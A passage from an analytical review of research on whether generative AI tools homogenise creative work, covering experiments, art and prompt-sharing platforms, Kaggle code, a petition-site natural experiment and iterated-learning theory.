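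As long as λx is below one half, pairs with one human-like work and one model-like work outnumber pairs of two model-like works. According to the fitted formula, making the model's output less like human work therefore increases collective diversity more at 50% adoption than making its outputs less like each other. However, this measure would also count strange work that nobody wants as diverse, and a tool could produce such work.

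### Mixing models and personas

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the single model with five from different companies. Each request went to one of the five, with an instruction to adopt a randomly chosen persona, such as a crime novel fan living in Washington. The table shows how much this changed diversity at full adoption, in percentage points of the unaided level.

| Who does what | Hypotheses | Stories |
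|---|---|---|
| Person copies the model's answer | +44 | +46 |
| Person drafts, model edits | +14 | +18 |
| Person supplies ideas, model writes | +13 | +18 |
| Model drafts, person edits | +4 | +14 |
| Model supplies ideas, person writes | −2 | +8 |

Mixing helped most where the model produced most of the answer, and it did little for people who wrote the final version themselves. For copied answers, personas accounted for more than half of the improvement in both domains, and the variety of models accounted for the rest. Because much of the gain came from asking in different ways, the result is easier to reconcile with Wenger and Kenett's finding that different chatbots give similar answers. When people in the follow-up study sorted the copied hypotheses from a similar mixture, they found 7.2 groups in a batch of 20, almost as many as in the unaided answers.

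*Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* describes a similar remedy for Doshi and Hauser's task. The study used ten AI personas to generate 300 story plots and found that giving writers these varied plots could preserve the diversity of their stories.

A shared tool doesn't have to homogenize what people make, but in practice someone has to supply the variety. A user who wants one good story has no reason to care whether it resembles a stranger's, and may prefer the default to the perspective of a randomly chosen crime fan. The experiments used forms with separate steps for ideas, drafts and edits, and people may divide the work differently in an ordinary chatbot conversation. When participants could choose, 67% accepted ideas from the model but only 50% accepted a finished answer. This is mildly encouraging, although the groups were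 small.

### Artists who adopt image generators

The main field evidence on images comes from a large art-sharing platform, where Zhou and Lee analysed over 4 million works by more than 50,000 users, including about 5,800 known adopters of image generators. They identified adopters from tags such as "Midjourney" and posts in AI art communities. They compared changes in adopters' work with changes in other artists' work over the same months. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a redesign of the site.

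Zhou and Lee measured novelty by how far each new picture was from all earlier pictures in their sample. They measured content novelty using descriptions of what each picture showed, and visual novelty using embeddings of the images themselves. Average content novelty fell after adoption. Maximum content novelty rose in the first several months, but the increase was only marginally significant. Average and maximum visual novelty both fell, so even adopters' most visually unusual pictures looked more like earlier work.

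Zhou and Lee suggest that adopters settled on a preferred style because prompts tend to follow a formula and because many people use the same publicly available model variants. Other users make many of those variants. If the second explanation is right, some of the visual convergence comes from users sharing variants, not just from the base model they have in common.

Individual artists had good reasons to adopt the tools. Adopters posted about seven extra works in the month of adoption and 15 extra the next month, after which their output fell but stayed above its old level. By the sixth month, the chance that someone who viewed one of their works would favourite it had risen from 2% to 3%. Favourites were also spread slightly more evenly among adopters than among other users. Favourites partly reflect fashion, so the increase doesn't prove that the pictures had improved.

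A rise in maximum novelty could come from a few unusually inventive people or from occasional discoveries by many. Zhou and colleagues tried to find out which by following 31,076 digital artists from August 2021 to December 2023. They matched AI users with similar artists on features such as earlier output and prominence, and repeated the matching to produce 1,000 pairs of groups. For each group they tracked the volume of the convex hull around the subjects of its artworks, the number of frontier works at the hull's corners and the number of artists who had made at least one.

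The two groups had similar hulls before Midjourney's first version came out in February 2022, and its release had no immediate effect. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared in October 2022, the AI users' hull gradually expanded faster than the other group's, and it had many more corners. The researchers interpret these two findings together as a sign of many small steps outwards rather than a few large ones.

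They suggest that Stable Diffusion made the difference because it was open-source. Users could train it on niche subjects, share their customised versions and control composition, while the closed tools offered little more than a prompt box. The timing fits but isn't strong evidence for this explanation, because by late 2022 many adopters had also had months to practise and image generators were improving quickly anyway. If the explanation is correct, it complicates the worry about sharing, because exchanging model variants would have widened the range of subjects while narrowing the range of styles.

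#### More attempts, fewer hits

AI users contributed more frontier works mainly because they made more pictures, which Zhou and colleagues call the productivity effect. They also found a dilution effect, in which any given picture was less likely to be a frontier work.

Suppose an artist makes 100 pictures a year and 4% of them are novel. With AI, the artist makes 200, but only 3% are novel. The number of novel pictures rises from four to six, but a visitor who opens a picture at random is less likely to see a novel one. If the artist used AI but still made 100 pictures, only three would be novel.

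After Midjourney's release, AI users had on average 2.2% more frontier works than the comparison group, but 2.1% fewer in samples cut to equal size. The difference of 4.3 points comes from their extra output. Zhou and colleagues found no evidence for what they call a human-AI effect, in which working with a model would make a person better at finding new ideas per attempt.

Artists who had explored few subjects before adopting the tool greatly increased their output, and this gained them the most frontier works. Those who had already explored widely produced about as much as before and seem to have kept the same rate of discovery. Dilution may therefore come less from the tool itself than from the habit of posting everything it makes.

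Frontier works also became less concentrated among the top contributors who used AI. Before the image generators arrived, the top tenth of artists who went on to use AI made nearly 35% of that group's frontier works. Their share rose after Midjourney's release, then fell to about 23% by the end of 2023. Among artists who didn't use AI, the top tenth made more than 30% throughout. The top AI users continued to produce frontier works regularly, so their share fell because other people had started producing them too. Most of these newcomers made occasional discoveries that they didn't repeat.

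Novelty in this study doesn't imply value, and the researchers didn't test which of the new works other artists took up. Artists also decided for themselves whether to adopt AI. Matching can account for their earlier output but not for a sudden burst of enthusiasm, which could lead someone both to try AI and to explore new subjects. Some artists probably hid their use of AI. The researchers estimate that their results would hold even if 30% of the comparison group had done so, in which case the measured effect would be about half its true size. The platform caters to hobbyists, so professionals may behave differently. The data end in December 2023, which leaves out three years in which generators improved and far more people took them up.

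### Wording converges more than strategy

On art platforms, it is hard to tell whether people have fewer ideas or just want to draw different things this year. But on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, many people write programs to solve the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

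The title refers to the number 42. Programmers often set a random seed, a number that makes a program's random steps repeatable. They generally think the choice of number is unimportant, and many pick 42 as a nod to Douglas Adams' comic novel. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of submissions with a seed used 42, and the share was growing by 0.3 percentage points a month. After the release, growth rose to 1.2 points a month, and by May 2026 the share had reached 91.9%.

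To see whether the rest of the code had converged too, Burtch replaced the seeds with a placeholder and compared submissions in two ways. The first compared the literal words and symbols, such as variable and function names. The second compared the general approach, using embeddings from a model built to find programs that do a particular job. When Burtch checked this distinction on artificial programs, the embeddings placed programs close together if they used the same method with different variable names, while the word comparison did the reverse.

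After ChatGPT came out, submissions to the same contest became more similar in wording but not significantly more similar in approach. The average distance in wording had been roughly flat and was about 0.78 when ChatGPT came out. Its trend then turned downwards by 0.0017 a month, which adds up to about 0.07 by mid-2026. Submissions converged most in routine parts of the code, such as variable names and the commands for loading data and drawing charts, and did not converge in their choice of machine-learning algorithm.

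Wording also converged, while approach didn't, among contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT, so the change doesn't seem to come only from newcomers who rely on AI. Burtch then used the style of comments in the code to estimate the share of submissions in each contest that came from AI. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the distance between wordings was 0.017 lower and the distance between approaches was 0.009 lower. The difference in approaches was statistically significant, so AI may narrow them a little, even though the trend over time doesn't show it.

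Burtch's explanation is that outputs converge on the choices people leave to the model, while the choices people make themselves stay varied. A contestant may ask for a particular algorithm without specifying the seed, so the model uses its default. This also fits the image results. An artist who asks for a walrus conducting an orchestra has chosen the subject but may leave the lighting, framing and brushwork to the generator, which would explain why the most unusual subjects became more unusual while visual novelty fell across the board.

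The explanation also suggests that Kaggle is a favourable case for variety. Contestants win by finding something that others have missed, and they know enough to tell the model which approach to take. Someone who needs a birthday poem or a company announcement may leave everything to the model, including the idea. As models become more capable, experts may do the same, because the model's choice of strategy is often better than theirs.

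### The petition experiment

The clearest causal evidence from a real platform comes from the petition site Change.org. In 2023 the site added a tool that turned a short description of a cause into a full petition, and fully launched it in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks earlier than in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this delay as a natural experiment. They collected 1.5 million petitions and compared changes in the first three countries with changes in Australia. People in all four countries could already use ChatGPT, so the comparison measures the effect of building a tool into the site.

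The researchers estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions by people who had access to it. Mean pairwise similarity between petitions rose by 0.056, or 23% of its earlier level of 0.240, although the vocabulary within each petition became about 6% more varied. Verbs like "stop" and "let" had dominated the titles, but words like "implement" and "establish" became much more common. Similarity would rise further if everyone used the tool. If exactly half of the petitions came from it and the rest didn't change, universal use would at least double the increase, because similarity is averaged over pairs.

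Some of the increase may reflect the length error that Liu and Shu identified, since the median petition had 110 words before the tool and gained about 54 more. Corpus and colleagues used a commercial encoder that should be less prone to this error, so length probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but the 23% figure could be too high.

Petitions written with access to the tool did no better, although independent raters judged them to be better written and more persuasive. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, a change that wasn't statistically significant. Polish may stop helping a petition stand out once most petitions have it. That would be the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser describe, except that here even the individual writers didn't benefit.

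### Why these designs don't isolate a loop

Rising adoption of an unchanging tool can make a loss of diversity grow over time and even speed up, so neither pattern is enough to show a feedback loop. Suppose that adoption rises from zero by 10 percentage points every month, while the model stays the same and nobody looks at anyone else's work. By the approximate formula for people who copy answers, 1 − 0.67x², the first month removes less than 1% of the original diversity. Going from 40% to 50% adoption removes 6%, and going from 80% to 90% removes 11%.

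This matters most for Burtch's results, which cover years of growing AI use. Companies also released many new models in that period, any of which could have had stronger defaults than the last. The data on the spread of 42 fit two explanations equally well. Models may have learned to prefer 42 from programmers and then passed the preference to later models through their output, which would be a real loop. Or one generation of models may have learned the habit from people, and more and more contestants then used those models. Burtch also removed direct copies of other contestants' code before measuring similarity, which makes the study better at detecting the shared-tool effect but worse at detecting imitation.

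The laboratory experiments exclude the feedback loop. Doshi and Hauser's writers saw ideas from GPT-4 but not each other's stories, and no model was trained on what they wrote. The main experiments by Nguyen and colleagues also exclude the loop. This makes the experiments good measurements of the shared-tool effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer mention feedback processes as one influence on creative diversity, but their average comes from comparisons between people with and without AI, so it can't show whether the effect compounds.

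On the art platform, people did see each other's pictures, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that artists probably learned from their peers. This complicates the comparison with artists who don't use AI. They browse the same site, so if generated pictures influence what they draw, the loop affects both groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes part of the loop's effect. In the worst case, the whole site could become more uniform while the difference between AI users and everyone else stayed the same.

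The petition study comes closest to a useful test of the feedback loop, because the model and its hidden instructions stayed fixed for the eleven weeks. A strong, fast loop should have made petitions more alike each week as people read and imitated the new style. Instead, similarity was about 0.05 higher throughout. That looks like a one-time effect of the tool, but eleven weeks is a short time for habits to spread, and many people who start a petition may never have read more than one or two others.

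## How prompts are copied and become conventions

Civitai and Midjourney's Discord server often show the prompt along with the picture. Other users can reuse a prompt that does well, and later visitors then see the same words alongside the new pictures, which would be a feedback loop.

Similar prompts don't prove that people are copying, because they have at least four possible causes:

- imitation, when a user takes wording from someone else's prompt
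- technical requirement, when a model gives worse pictures unless the prompt contains certain words
- a changing user base, when newcomers want different pictures from those that earlier users wanted
- adaptation, when people working separately find by trial and error that the same wording works

### Where users get their wording

Users learn from forums as well as galleries. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts* (Han and Iliadis, 2024) analysed a month's top posts in three Reddit communities around New Year 2024. Members of r/StableDiffusion shared workflows, models and training techniques. Those on r/midjourney talked more about prompts, while those on r/weirddalle mostly competed to make the most entertaining picture.

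Through guides, prompt wording reaches people who never saw the picture it came from. Pony Diffusion V6 XL, an image model used mainly for cartoon, anime and animal characters, responds to quality labels called score tags. Its maker explained them on Discord. A Civitai user copied the explanation into a spreadsheet of advice and mentioned it in a comment, then made a page for it, *Pony Diffusion V6 XL Prompting Resources and Info*, because the comment had been buried. ComfyOnline's *ComfyUI Easy Pony*, which draws on that page and three other articles, is an add-on that puts the tags into prompts automatically, so its users can follow the convention without having read about it.

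Shared LoRAs also spread words, because many respond to a trigger word that the user has to include in the prompt. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) examined the trigger words of LoRAs on Civitai and found that nonstandard or made-up ones are common. Users wouldn't guess a word like "fashigirlv7", which turns up in Civitai prompts, so they have to copy it exactly, and the word spreads as the LoRA becomes popular.

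Even ordinary-looking prompt words can come from a model's training captions. People who train LoRAs usually let software caption their training images. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, looked at the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai and could identify the captioning system for about 11,000. More than 70% of these matched the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime image board where people label pictures with short tags such as "1girl". Only 14% matched CLIP Interrogator, which writes full sentences. A LoRA trained on Danbooru tags will probably respond best to the same tags, so a user who types "1girl" may be using a captioning program's vocabulary rather than copying another user.

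Some downloadable add-ons package a negative prompt, a list of defects to avoid, into a single word. Wagner and Cetinic list the 30 most popular add-ons in January 2025, and about ten are of this kind. The most popular of the 30, EasyNegative, had 594,253 downloads. Its users no longer need to paste in a long list of defects, but they all use the same list.

### The rise and fall of "trending on artstation"

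ArtStation is a portfolio site for artists who work in games and entertainment, and in 2022 many people added "trending on artstation" to their prompts to get more polished pictures. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) compared three collections of prompts. In the first, from Stable Diffusion's test period in August 2022, "artstation" was the second most common phrase and "trending on artstation" the fourth. In the second, from Midjourney in the early summer of 2022, they ranked fourth and eighth. In the third, from Midjourney in October and November 2023, both had dropped out of the top ten.

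McCormack and colleagues think people probably used "trending on artstation" because Stable Diffusion's early guides recommended it and early versions of the model needed it to make good pictures. If so, the phrase was largely a technical requirement, and its use faded because later versions didn't need it.

That explanation is incomplete, however. The Midjourney prompts of 2022 predate Stable Diffusion's public release, so those users can't have learned the phrase from Stable Diffusion guides. The phrase is also too odd for thousands of people to have thought of separately, so it must have spread between communities. This makes it a fairly clear case of imitation, even if people only kept using it because it worked.

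Artists' names followed a similar course. In the Stable Diffusion collection, Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, appeared in 9.6% of the prompts that mentioned anyone by name. On Midjourney, the ten most popular artists accounted for 15.5% of such prompts in 2022 but only 3.0% in 2023. The film director Wes Anderson was the most popular in 2023, with 0.5%. The number of users in the samples grew from 1,681 to 34,429 between the two years. Many early users liked fantasy and game art, while later users also asked for painters, sculptors, photographers and architects.

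Here, a convention weakened and the range of references widened as more people joined. McCormack and colleagues are still pessimistic about the images, concluding that most people want "more of the same". They used software to caption 536,014 images that users had chosen to enlarge, and found that the most common subjects were women (22% of images) and men (16%). But these images were all from 2023, so the analysis can't show whether the subjects had become less varied.

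Image-to-text software may also have kept the phrase in use. Words like "artstation" appear throughout Han and Iliadis's analysis of Reddit pictures from the winter of 2023–24, but they came from a program the researchers used to guess a prompt for each picture, not from the users. Anyone who used such a program to recover a prompt and then pasted in the result would be using the phrase again.

### Civitai's prompts, month by month

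*Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) is the largest study of prompts over time. It uses the Civitai posts collected in *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024), which come from 52,905 contributors and date from October 2023 to April 2024. With exact repeats removed, the study's dataset contains 2,747,380 unique prompts.

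The researchers found that prompts became much more repetitive. The effective number of words, which is lower when a few words dominate, fell from about 3,500–3,600 in early 2024 to below 2,000 by April. Repeated four-word sequences also became more common. The researchers checked their measures on equal samples of 213,779 prompts per month, so the site's growth doesn't explain the change in repetition.

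They also counted near-duplicates using Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of words in two prompts:

similarity = number of words in both prompts / number of words in either prompt

The paper cuts each prompt to 20 words and counts it as a near-duplicate if its similarity to another prompt is at least 0.8. It describes this as sharing 16 of 20 words, but two prompts of 20 different words each that share 16 have 24 different words between them, so their similarity is only 16/24, or 0.67. They need to share at least 18 words to reach 0.8.

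Near-duplicates rose from 58% to 74% of prompts, calculated from the counts in the study's appendix. The study's text gives 68% to 73% until January and above 83% by April, but those figures are the percentage of near-duplicates that came from one group of users, whom the researchers call consistent repeaters. The table shows the corrected share along with other changes on the site. Its last column, from De Rosa Palmini and colleagues' earlier paper, is the share of images that Civitai rated above PG-13.

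| Month | Active users | Unique prompts | Words per prompt | Near-duplicates | Above PG-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 8,320 | 213,779 | 37 | 58% | 55% |
| November | 9,341 | 274,999 | 38 | 60% | 58% |
| December | 10,552 | 309,649 | 38 | 61% | 56% |
| January 2024 | 12,060 | 334,407 | 37 | 60% | 59% |
| February | 12,771 | 362,012 | 39 | 63% | 61% |
| March | 15,200 | 516,410 | 41 | 68% | 65% |
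| April | 21,129 | 764,838 | 47 | 74% | 73% |

Even the corrected rise may be too steep, because April had more than three times as many prompts as October, so each prompt was more likely to have a close match. The prompts had also become longer, which raises the score for repeated sequences. The study's strongest evidence that wording converged is the fall in the effective number of words. Neither problem applies to that measure, since a larger sample would tend to raise it.

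The subjects of prompts changed less. The researchers grouped phrases into topics and found 72 in October, 83 in December and 89 in February, before the number fell in March. They also report that the number of topics per prompt fell, but that ratio is almost bound to fall as prompts multiply, because the number of broad topics is limited. As in Burtch's study of Kaggle code, wording converged more clearly than the ideas behind it.

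### Repeating oneself and copying others

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic sorted users by whether they reused their own prompts. Consistent repeaters, who submitted at least one identical prompt more than once in every month they were active, made up 47% of users and wrote 72% of unique prompts. Non-repeaters made up 39% of users and wrote 3%. In equal samples, consistent repeaters had an effective vocabulary of 2,909 words, compared with 3,719 for non-repeaters. The researchers describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which active users establish patterns and newcomers adopt them.

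But repeating one's own prompt isn't copying, nor is it a sign of low creativity, because the data contain only images that people chose to post. Someone who posts four pictures made from one prompt, as a photographer might post four shots of the same model, counts as a repeater. The consistent repeaters were also far more active, with about 80 unique prompts each compared with four for non-repeaters, so they had many more chances to repeat one. A sample that includes several variations by the same person will also have a narrower vocabulary than a sample of strangers' prompts, whether or not anyone copied someone else.

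Consistent repeaters grew from 35% of users in October to 55% in April, partly because of how the groups are defined. Occasional repeaters reused prompts in some months but not in others, so someone who first appeared in April couldn't be one. More than half of April's users were new that month. As expected, the number of consistent repeaters rose from 7,060 to 11,618 between March and April, while the number of occasional repeaters fell.

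The near-duplicate count has a similar weakness, since a user who changes one word of their own prompt creates a near-duplicate without copying anyone. A better test would sample one prompt per person per month. Without such a sample, the number of people who used each common pattern is more informative than the number of prompts. The next table lists some of the largest patterns in shortened form. The study's table lacks a prompt count for the first pattern, but its other totals imply about 247,000.

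| Pattern | Prompts | Users | Prompts per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece, best quality, detailed face, 1girl, blonde hair, 8k | about 247,000 | 9,003 | 27 |
| ultra realistic, 8k uhd, dslr, film grain, 1girl blonde | 61,143 | 4,301 | 14 |
| 30 years, glossy lip, elegant makeup, masterpiece | 34,786 | 928 | 37 |
| european woman, closeup, necklace, purple iris | 28,198 | 308 | 92 |
| gothic outfit LoRA, fashion photography, 1girl | 24,170 | 4,656 | 5 |

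The fourth pattern looks like a few hundred people making many variations on one picture. The first is much stronger evidence of sharing, because 9,003 people used it, about one contributor in six. It was already present in October, before the Pony model came out, so Pony's tags can't explain it. But users could have copied it from example prompts on a model's page rather than from each other's posts.

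The gothic outfit pattern is even harder to explain without sharing. It contains the name of a particular LoRA followed by "06", which is probably a strength setting of 0.6 that lost its punctuation when the researchers cleaned the data. In that case, thousands of people used the same file at the same strength with much the same surrounding words. "Masterpiece12" and "skin11", which appear in other common patterns, are probably settings of 1.2 and 1.1 that tell the model to give those words extra weight. Two people without a common source are less likely to choose the same weight for "masterpiece" than to choose the word itself.

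### Pony Diffusion's tags

The sharpest fall in vocabulary came after February 2024. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic suggest that one reason was Pony Diffusion V6 XL, released in January. Its maker ranked training images by quality and included the rankings in their captions, which taught the model to associate "score_9" with the best images. Users who type the tag are in effect asking for images like the top-ranked ones.

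*Pony Diffusion V6*, the maker's page for the model, gives a default prompt that begins with six score tags, from "score_9" and "score_8_up" down to "score_4_up". Earlier Pony models needed only "score_9". The longer string came from a training problem that it was too late to fix. Stable Diffusion Art's tutorial *Pony Diffusion XL v6 prompt tags* tells readers to start with the top three to six tags rather than use any of them alone. By April, "score_9" had become one of Civitai's most common prompt conventions, appearing in about 46% of the site's unique prompts (roughly 350,000).

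The study also reports that the string appeared in 39.58% of prompts in February, but this can't be right, because "Score_9" isn't among that month's ten most common words and the tenth appeared in only 26% of prompts. Users therefore adopted the tags later and more suddenly than the text implies.

At the same time, the community was replacing older stock words with new ones. "Detailed" fell from 72% of prompts in October to 55% in April, and "masterpiece" fell from 40% in October to 28% in March, then left the top ten. These counts contradict the researchers' own statement that words such as "detailed", "quality" and "masterpiece" became increasingly dominant.

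A rough calculation shows how much the score tags could have reduced the effective number of words by themselves. Let H be the entropy of all the other words and q the share of words that are score tags. If the six tags are equally common, then

new entropy = (1 − q)H + q log 6 − q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

The word counts imply that score tags made up at most about 5% of April's words. By the formula, that share would lower the effective number from 3,600 to about 3,200. The actual figure was below 2,000, so the tags alone explain at most about a quarter of the fall.

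Pony may explain more of it indirectly, because it also responds to Danbooru-style tags for the rest of the picture, and those come from a more limited vocabulary than ordinary sentences. Users who wanted good results had reason to adopt both. They would have done so to meet a technical requirement rather than to imitate other users, although imitation could have led them to Pony in the first place, if they chose it because they had seen other people's Pony pictures.

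The user base was changing too. The share of images rated above PG-13 rose from 61% in February to 73% in April, and the share of prompts containing the word "breast" rose from 28% in October to 59% in April. Wagner and Cetinic found that the trend continued, with the share of images above the site's lowest rating rising from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. A site that specialises in one kind of picture will have more repetitive prompts even if newcomers were already interested in that kind of picture when they arrived. Pony was known for explicit images and may have attracted some of those newcomers, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

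The growing share of repeaters explains much less. If each group's vocabulary had stayed the same, even replacing all non-repeaters with consistent repeaters would have reduced the effective number of words only to about 2,900. But the effective number of words fell within every group.

#### What happened to the pictures

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also measured the diversity of the images with the Vendi score, using 10,000 images from each group of users every month. Visual diversity generally rose from October to February, then fell markedly. In the first few months, near-duplicate prompts therefore became slightly more common while the images became more varied, which doesn't fit well with the idea that repeated wording was already making the images alike.

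The later fall was largest among occasional repeaters and non-repeaters, the users who supposedly experimented most. A habit of the most active repeaters wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, but a new model that everyone could download might. Pony also had a recognisable look, so pictures made with it could resemble each other whatever the prompts contained. Comparing images from the same model over time would help separate the effect of the model from that of repeated prompts.

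The researchers report a correlation of 0.52 between the effective number of words and visual diversity. The p-value is consistent with 28 data points, probably seven months for each of the three groups and for all users combined. These points aren't independent, because the figures for all users include those for the three groups, and neighbouring months resemble each other. Part of the correlation may also reflect lasting differences between the groups rather than changes over time.

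In a separate test on clusters of similar prompts, image similarity had a correlation of 0.33 with shared words and 0.43 with shared meaning. Squaring these correlations gives R², the proportion of variation explained, which is about 11% for shared words and 18% for shared meaning. The paper lists R² as 0.182 for shared words and 0.109 for shared meaning, but these values appear to be swapped. Similar prompts tend to go with similar pictures, but most of the variation comes from something else, such as the model, the LoRAs or the settings.

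### Learning what the model likes

Users' prompts can also converge without a guide or a gallery. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) examines how people revised their prompts on Midjourney in early 2023. The researchers divided 169,620 prompts by 30,394 users into threads, each containing one person's series of attempts at a picture. They assumed that users liked the images they asked to enlarge.

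Successful prompts were slightly longer, at 16.7 words compared with 14.8. They also had a higher proportion of "magic words" (10.9% compared with 9.6%), which are words like "8K" and "beautiful" that are common in prompts but add little to the description. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, users wrote longer prompts as they went on, repeated more words and used a slightly higher proportion of magic words. Their prompts also became more predictable to a language model.

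Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations and find some support for both. Users may notice details they forgot to mention, which would make the prompts longer. They may also learn the kind of language the model handles best, which would explain the magic words. Learning the model's language could make different people's prompts more alike, since everyone is adapting to the same model, but adding details needn't, because each person is describing a different picture.

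The effects are small. A classifier that saw only the prompt could tell whether the user had enlarged an image 58.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The finding that short prompts grew and long ones shrank towards a common length may partly reflect how the researchers grouped the threads. They split them by whether the last prompt was longer than the first, and threads that start with a short prompt are more likely to end with a longer one even if length varies at random. The prompts also came from a public channel, where users could pick up magic words from each other between attempts, so the study can't fully separate adaptation from imitation.

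*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,893 people each worked alone to recreate a picture in at least ten attempts, without knowing which of three systems they were using. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using the older DALL-E 2 did, and the gap grew as they practised. The DALL-E 3 users also changed their wording less from one prompt to the next, which suggests that people repeat and refine their wording when it gets them better results.

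The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. The better model accounted for about half of the improvement in how closely the pictures matched the target, and the users' adaptation accounted for the rest. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2. How well a prompt works therefore depends partly on the model, and a new model can make old habits useless. The experiment shows that users adapt their prompts even without copying each other, but it didn't measure whether this adaptation made different people's prompts more alike.

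### Buttons that replace typing

A site's design affects how much people write. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (Torricelli, Martino and colleagues, 2024) compared two services soon after their launch. On Stable Diffusion's Discord server, users had to submit a prompt for each new request. On Pick-a-Pic, they saw two pictures and clicked on the one they preferred, and the site replaced the other with a new picture from the same prompt. The researchers matched 992 Pick-a-Pic users with Discord users who had made a similar number of requests.

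The Pick-a-Pic users wrote 8.7 unique prompts on average, compared with 58 for the Discord users. Much of this difference arises because each click on Pick-a-Pic counted as another submission of the same prompt. But the Pick-a-Pic prompts were also shorter, and only the Discord prompts got longer with practice. On Discord, 63% of users changed topic at least half the time. Almost all Pick-a-Pic users changed topic less than once in five requests, and 26% never did. Pick-a-Pic users took about four to eight requests to move as far from their starting point as a Discord user typically moved in one.

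Users weren't randomly assigned to the services, and Pick-a-Pic asked its users to rate pictures, so some may have come to judge rather than to create. The study also measures how much each person explored, not how diverse the group's pictures were. A thousand people who each stick to a different unusual subject could together produce a very diverse set of pictures.

The Discord prompts come from the same collection in which "trending on artstation" was the fourth most common phrase. People who wrote many long prompts on many topics still ended them with the same stock words. Making users type may encourage them to explore more subjects, but it also gives them more opportunities to pick up conventions.

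### Whether plain sentences ended the conventions

If people used stock phrases only because models needed them, the phrases should have disappeared once models could understand ordinary sentences. This partly happened on Midjourney. Between 2022 and 2023, the average prompt became about a third shorter and "trending on artstation" dropped out of the top ten phrases, though "8k" and "cinematic" stayed.

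Pony's makers have moved in the same direction. *Pony V7*, the page for the successor model, promotes "intuitive natural language prompts". According to the model card, *pony-v7-base*, all the training images had detailed captions as well as tags, and quality tags such as "score_9" have a much weaker effect than in V6. Users had already started to remove the need for these tags. In August 2024 DucHaiten, who makes variants of Pony, released one that worked well with or without them.

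But the tags carried over to a later model. In shiboishi's *Pony scoring system concerns*, a user of a newer model complains that its developers adopted the same scoring system. The user blames stacked score tags for a "Pony AI slop" look and says that they overpower the styles of artists named in the prompt. This is one person's opinion of a preview version, but it shows how a convention can pass from one model to the next when developers use it to label training images. The next model then also requires tags such as "score_9", partly because using them was already a convention.

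Guides also still recommend tags. *The Civitai Prompting Compass*, online in December 2025, recommends sentences for the overall idea and tags for the details, and it describes Pony as a model with its own language. *A Deep Guide to DucHaiten-Pony_no-score_v7.0*, which introduces a variant with 55 trigger words for different styles, advises people to keep their favourite combination secret so that nobody else can reproduce it. The words form 1,485 possible pairs alone, so secrecy could preserve some variety even among people who use the same file.

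When users type plain sentences, a program can still add stock wording that they don't see. DALL-E 3 normally passed a user's prompt to GPT-4, which rewrote it before the image model received it. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, this rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, often because it added unwanted details or changed the meaning. When everyone's prompts go through the same rewriting program, the prompts people type could become more varied while the instructions that reach the image model become more alike, and researchers who counted only what users type would miss this.

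Developers may also have a reason to keep structured prompts. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) found that image models reached a lower training error when their prompts contained more structured language. People might then learn a new format, or software might write prompts in that format for them.

No study appears to have repeated De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's measurements on prompts from 2025 or 2026, so it isn't clear how far the old conventions have faded. The closest evidence is a master's thesis on pictures rather than prompts. *Quantifying Stylistic Convergence in Stable Diffusion Models* compared four versions of Stable Diffusion and found that newer ones had stronger default styles, especially when the prompt gave little guidance. But pictures people made with models based on SDXL, the version Pony V6 is built on, varied more in style than those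 made with models based on the older SD1.5. The thesis suggests that better control over the pictures and a wider choice of user-made variants may have outweighed the stronger defaults.

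## What happens when users remix each other's images

When one user remixes an image, another may remix the result. If the changes tend in one direction, a long series of remixes can produce an image that nobody set out to make. Psychologists call this kind of process iterated learning, which Smith (2025) defines in *Iterated Learning* as learning from people who themselves learned in the same way.

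### How content drifts as people pass it on

In experiments published in 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people study a story or picture and reproduce it from memory, then gave each reproduction to the next person in a chain. He concluded that the stories and pictures drifted towards what people already expected.

Stories are hard to score, so a 2007 experiment used bars on a screen. Each student saw horizontal bars of different widths and learned the height of the vertical bar paired with each. The student then gave heights for 50 widths, half of them new, and those answers were used to teach the next student. There were 32 chains of nine students. In eight chains, the first student learned that wider bars went with taller ones. In the others, the first student learned the reverse, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on "wider means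 taller", usually within a few students. Three settled on the reverse, and one never settled.

Thomas Griffiths and colleagues explained this kind of result with Bayes' rule. A learner starts with a prior, p(h), which is how likely each possible rule h seems before any evidence, and updates it after seeing data d:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)

Suppose each learner picks a rule with the probability p(h | d) and uses it to produce the next learner's data. If one learner's rule follows the prior, the data will appear with probability p(d), and the next learner will pick rule h with probability

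Σ p(h | d) p(d) = p(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself, and under fairly general conditions a chain that starts anywhere else ends up there too. In the long run the first lesson doesn't matter. Smith notes that the match with the prior is exact only in restricted cases, and that other pressures also count. Languages, for example, have to be useful as well as easy to learn.

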